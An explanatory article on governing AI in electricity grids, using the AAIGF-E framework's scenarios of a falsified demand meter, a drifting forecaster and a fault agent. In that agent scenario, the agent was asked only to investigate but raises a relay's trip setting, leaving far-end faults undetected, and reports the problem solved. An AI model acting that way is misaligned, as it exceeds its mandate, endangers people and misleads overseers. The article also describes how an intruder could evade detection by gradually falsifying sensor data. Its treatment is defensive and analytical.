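The second sensor has to be accurate enough. Current sensors made for protection relays are typically accurate to about 1%, or 0.3 MW here, because their main job is to measure very large fault currents. The relay's own sensor would easily reveal a 5 MW error. But if both instruments can be wrong by 0.3 MW, they can differ by 0.6 MW when neither is faulty, so an alarm set at 0.35 MW would keep sounding for no reason. A sensor of the quality used for billing might be accurate to 0.05 MW. With an alarm at 0.35 MW, the largest error that could then escape is:

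0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 MW

This is exactly what the filter can tolerate.

A patient intruder could defeat a comparison with the forecast. If the intruder lowers the reading by another 0.2 MW each day, it will be 5 MW too low after 25 days. A forecaster that learns from recent readings will adapt to the false values, so each day's reading will look normal. Comparing two sensors would still reveal the change within two or three days, unless the intruder could alter both.

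In the assurance phase, testers should try errors of several sizes. A single test with a reading of 10 MW would set off the 20% alarm and suggest that it works, but tests at 0.5, 1.5 and 5 MW would show that it doesn't.

When the sensors disagree, the gateway should stop the charging, since the batteries are adding load. Staff can then calculate demand by subtracting the batteries' charging power from the second sensor's reading. They should compare both sensors' archives to find the date the readings began to differ, because every decision since then used false data. They should also repair the meter, but restoring an older version of the AI would achieve nothing, because the model was never at fault.

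### An agent that was asked only to investigate

A relay disconnects one of the district's feeders, and an engineer asks the fault agent to find out why. The relay trips at 400 amps. The agent correctly concludes that a factory's large motor tripped it by briefly drawing 450 amps while starting, and that there was no short circuit. The agent then raises the relay's setting to 600 amps to prevent this from happening again, and reports that the problem is solved.

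For now, the feeder is back in service and the motor starts without trouble. But a short circuit at the far end of the line might draw only 500 amps, because the line's resistance limits the current. The new setting will not detect that fault, although the old one would have. The line could keep feeding a fallen conductor until someone saw it or a fire started.

The cause is that the engineer asked for an investigation, but the agent was using a login that could also change settings. Rana has written separately about this kind of gradual widening of what an agent can do, and calls it authority drift.

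Agents make the mismatch more likely because they choose which tools to use. *A-CPES* (Zhang and Sun, 2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, describes the agent as an outer control loop that calls the dispatch programs. An owner who restricts only the dispatch program therefore leaves the agent's other tools unrestricted. Zhang and Sun want the whole authorisation scheme rebuilt to cover the agent before it starts work, which agrees with AAIGF-E's emphasis on the early phases.

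For the fault agent, the safest design is to copy relay records to an archive and let the agent read only the archive, so that the agent has no route to the relay. If its analysis suggests a setting is wrong, it can draft a work order for a protection engineer.

Testers should check this with a case that gives the agent a reason to act, such as a relay whose setting is obviously unsuitable. They should also try to change a test relay's setting themselves from the agent's account, to confirm that the account lacks permission. Without that block, an agent that behaved well in 50 trials might still change the setting in the 51st. They should review any refused attempts too, because these show what the agent would do if someone later gave it wider access by mistake.

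Monitoring the feeder would not reveal the change, since voltage, current and supply all look normal until the next fault. The owner has to compare the settings with an approved list. If a program does this every night, a wrong setting lasts about 12 hours on average before anyone can notice it, compared with about six months if the inspection is yearly.

Revoking the agent's access stops further changes but does not reverse this one. Someone has to restore the 400 amp setting, then look for anything else the agent altered. Staff might have only two logged changes to check for that month if the agent had its own account, but if it borrowed an engineer's login, they might have 60 and would have to work out who made each one. Many utilities would probably struggle here, given the poor records that Wilden reports.

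The agent's reasoning may still be useful. The factory's motor did trip the relay, and a protection engineer might add a short delay so the relay ignores brief surges. The agent can return with read-only access while the engineer considers the change.

Misleading text in an agent's inputs remains an unsolved gap, in this framework as elsewhere.

### A forecaster that slowly goes out of date

NACD, an American association of company directors, describes a hypothetical case in which a board committee approves AI to predict maintenance needs at a power plant. The proposal has passed every standard review, the model is validated and the vendor is credible. Six months later the model starts to go wrong. Calculations for a growing district show how this could happen.

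Suppose a program forecasts evening demand of 26 MW, and a scheduler uses the forecast to set the next day's charging at 3 MW. New homes then add 0.2 MW of evening demand each month, which the forecaster does not learn about. The scheduler's 1 MW margin is gone after:

1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 months

After six months demand is 27.2 MW, and the transformer carries 30.2 MW. After ten months it carries 31 MW.

The usual accuracy report might not show this. At six months the evening forecast is 1.2 MW too low, an error of 4.4%. If the new demand appears only during two evening hours, it adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the day's average error. A manager who sees the monthly average rise from 1.5% to 1.9% would see little reason to worry.

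The decay is also predictable, because the company has to approve each new connection and its planning staff know about the homes before anyone moves in. The forecaster's approval could lapse once new connections reach 0.5 MW, well before any statistical test has enough data to detect a trend. Before approval, testers can add 0.5, 1 and 2 MW to a year of recorded evening demand and see which increase first causes the schedule to overload the transformer. This gives the monitoring team a threshold in megawatts, which the drift tests can use when checking the evening hours separately.

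Alarm thresholds can become unreliable over time, just as models can. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that if thresholds drift unnoticed, or someone manipulates the training data, an AI can keep producing plausible outputs that are no longer reliable. An engineer tired of false alarms might raise a limit from 0.5 MW to 1 MW during a busy week and forget about it. Putting alarm limits under the same change control as the model prevents this and takes little extra work.

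How much harm an outdated forecast does depends on what stands behind it. If the schedule goes straight to the batteries, the transformer overloads. If the filter checks each setpoint against a working demand meter, it cuts the charging after ten months to:

30 − 28 − 1 = 1 MW

The transformer is then safe, but the batteries receive only 2 MWh over two hours instead of the planned 6 MWh, so they may be short of energy the next time the district needs it. A rising number of cuts in the filter's log would be a sign that the forecaster is getting worse.

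Once staff know the forecast is poor, they can schedule from the highest evening demand measured in the past week, plus a margin. This method is crude, but the measured demand includes the new homes. Going back to an earlier version of the forecaster would make the forecast worse, because that version was trained on even older demand data. The forecaster therefore has to be retrained on recent data and returned to service in stages, like any other new version.

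### How good is the evidence for AAIGF-E?

The *Smart Cities* paper reports agreement on 155 of 175 decisions (89%) about how the framework's controls map to other standards. Agreement this high suggests that the controls are worded clearly enough for different people to read them the same way, which helps a company that has to satisfy several standards at once.

Some of that agreement could be chance. Suppose two reviewers picked answers at random but each chose "no match" 80% of the time. They would still agree on:

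0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of decisions

The reported 89% is clearly better than that, though less impressive than it first looks. It also doesn't show whether the controls work, because two people can agree perfectly that a control matches a clause in a standard even if neither prevents any failures.

In a scenario separate from the three above, four of five experts chose the option the framework recommends. With so few people, the true share among similar experts could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. If there were only two options and each expert picked one at random, with equal probability, at least four of the five would pick the recommended one about 19% of the time. The result therefore justifies little more than further study of the framework.

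No utility has tried the framework in live operation. The three scenarios show on paper how the controls would connect, so they cannot show whether busy staff would apply the controls correctly or how many failures the controls would miss. Rana also offers advisory work on AI governance to utilities, so he has an interest in the framework's adoption. Still, the 2003 blackout is good evidence for its central idea, that response depends on preparation, because FirstEnergy had no automatic way to disconnect customers when it needed one.

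A useful trial could be run in a simulated substation instead of on a live grid. Researchers could plant a false meter reading, an altered relay setting and a slowly growing forecast error. Some teams would prepare with the framework and others with their usual procedures, and the researchers would record how many faults each group found and how long it took. Zhang and Sun have made their own framework easier to test in this way by stating eight ways an agent can fail as predictions that evidence could disprove.

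### Would 111 controls produce safety or paperwork?

Many engineers will look at a list of 111 controls and expect forms. The work is certainly considerable. If each control takes eight hours to apply and document, one AI system takes:

111 × 8 = 888 hours, or about 22 working weeks for one person

A utility with 20 AI systems would need nearly 18,000 hours of work. Some of those hours would come from the engineers who test relays and calibrate meters, so a badly run programme could make the grid less safe.

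Counting completed controls can also mislead. An owner that had applied 110 of the 111 controls could report 99% completion to its board. If the missing control was the second sensor on the transformer, the false meter would still cause a 34 MW load. NACD's committee made a similar mistake when it relied on reviews designed for office software. NACD argues that physical equipment also needs staged deployment and rigorous tests of manual fallback.

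*Beyond Task Success* (2026), which surveys ways to evaluate and govern AI agents, explains why this happens. Governance standards set out what a company should manage, but they do not specify where in the software to check an approval, how to block an unsafe action or what to record to replay a disputed action. Their value depends on whether companies turn them into technical controls. For example, a rule that agents must act within their assigned role does not stop the fault agent from changing relay settings until someone removes its permission to do so.

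An owner can judge each control by asking what would happen differently at the substation if it were missing. Without the approved list of relay settings, the nightly comparison could not run and the 600 amp setting would stay, so the list is worth having even though it is paperwork. A ten-page statement of AI principles that no engineer consults would fail this test.

Matching the controls to the consequences reduces the work further. EPRI (2026) plans tiered assessments of this kind for SAFERai.power, which has more than 25 founding members. Suppose that three of the utility's 20 systems could damage equipment and get all 111 controls, while the other 17 get 20 each:

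3 × 111 + 17 × 20 = 673 controls, instead of 2,220

This is a 70% reduction. It also creates a risk, because a system in the lower tier can gain influence over time, as a forecaster does when someone connects it to a scheduler. The owner should review a system's tier whenever its connections change.

Companies can share some of the remaining work. The Internet Security Alliance (2026) recommends replacing one-off governance with design patterns that different industries can reuse, and wants boards to demand "evidence, not aspirations". A tested design for a read-only relay archive could serve hundreds of utilities, but each would still have to check its own accounts and connections.

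Cancelling weak projects early would save even more. Idaho National Laboratory cites cross-industry data in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI. Even if that figure is too pessimistic for utilities, a project that cannot outperform a conventional program should be cancelled before anyone starts on its 111 controls.

Some records are necessary even though they prevent nothing by themselves. A NERC standard will require utilities to monitor their internal networks for intruders by October 2028, and many are turning to AI to sort thousands of daily alerts. An opinion piece in Utility Dive warns that auditors will not accept "the model determined it" as an explanation for why the AI flagged one event and ignored another. A log of each event's score and the threshold in force would help explain those decisions, and would let staff rerun last month's events with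 a lower threshold to see which intrusions they might have missed.
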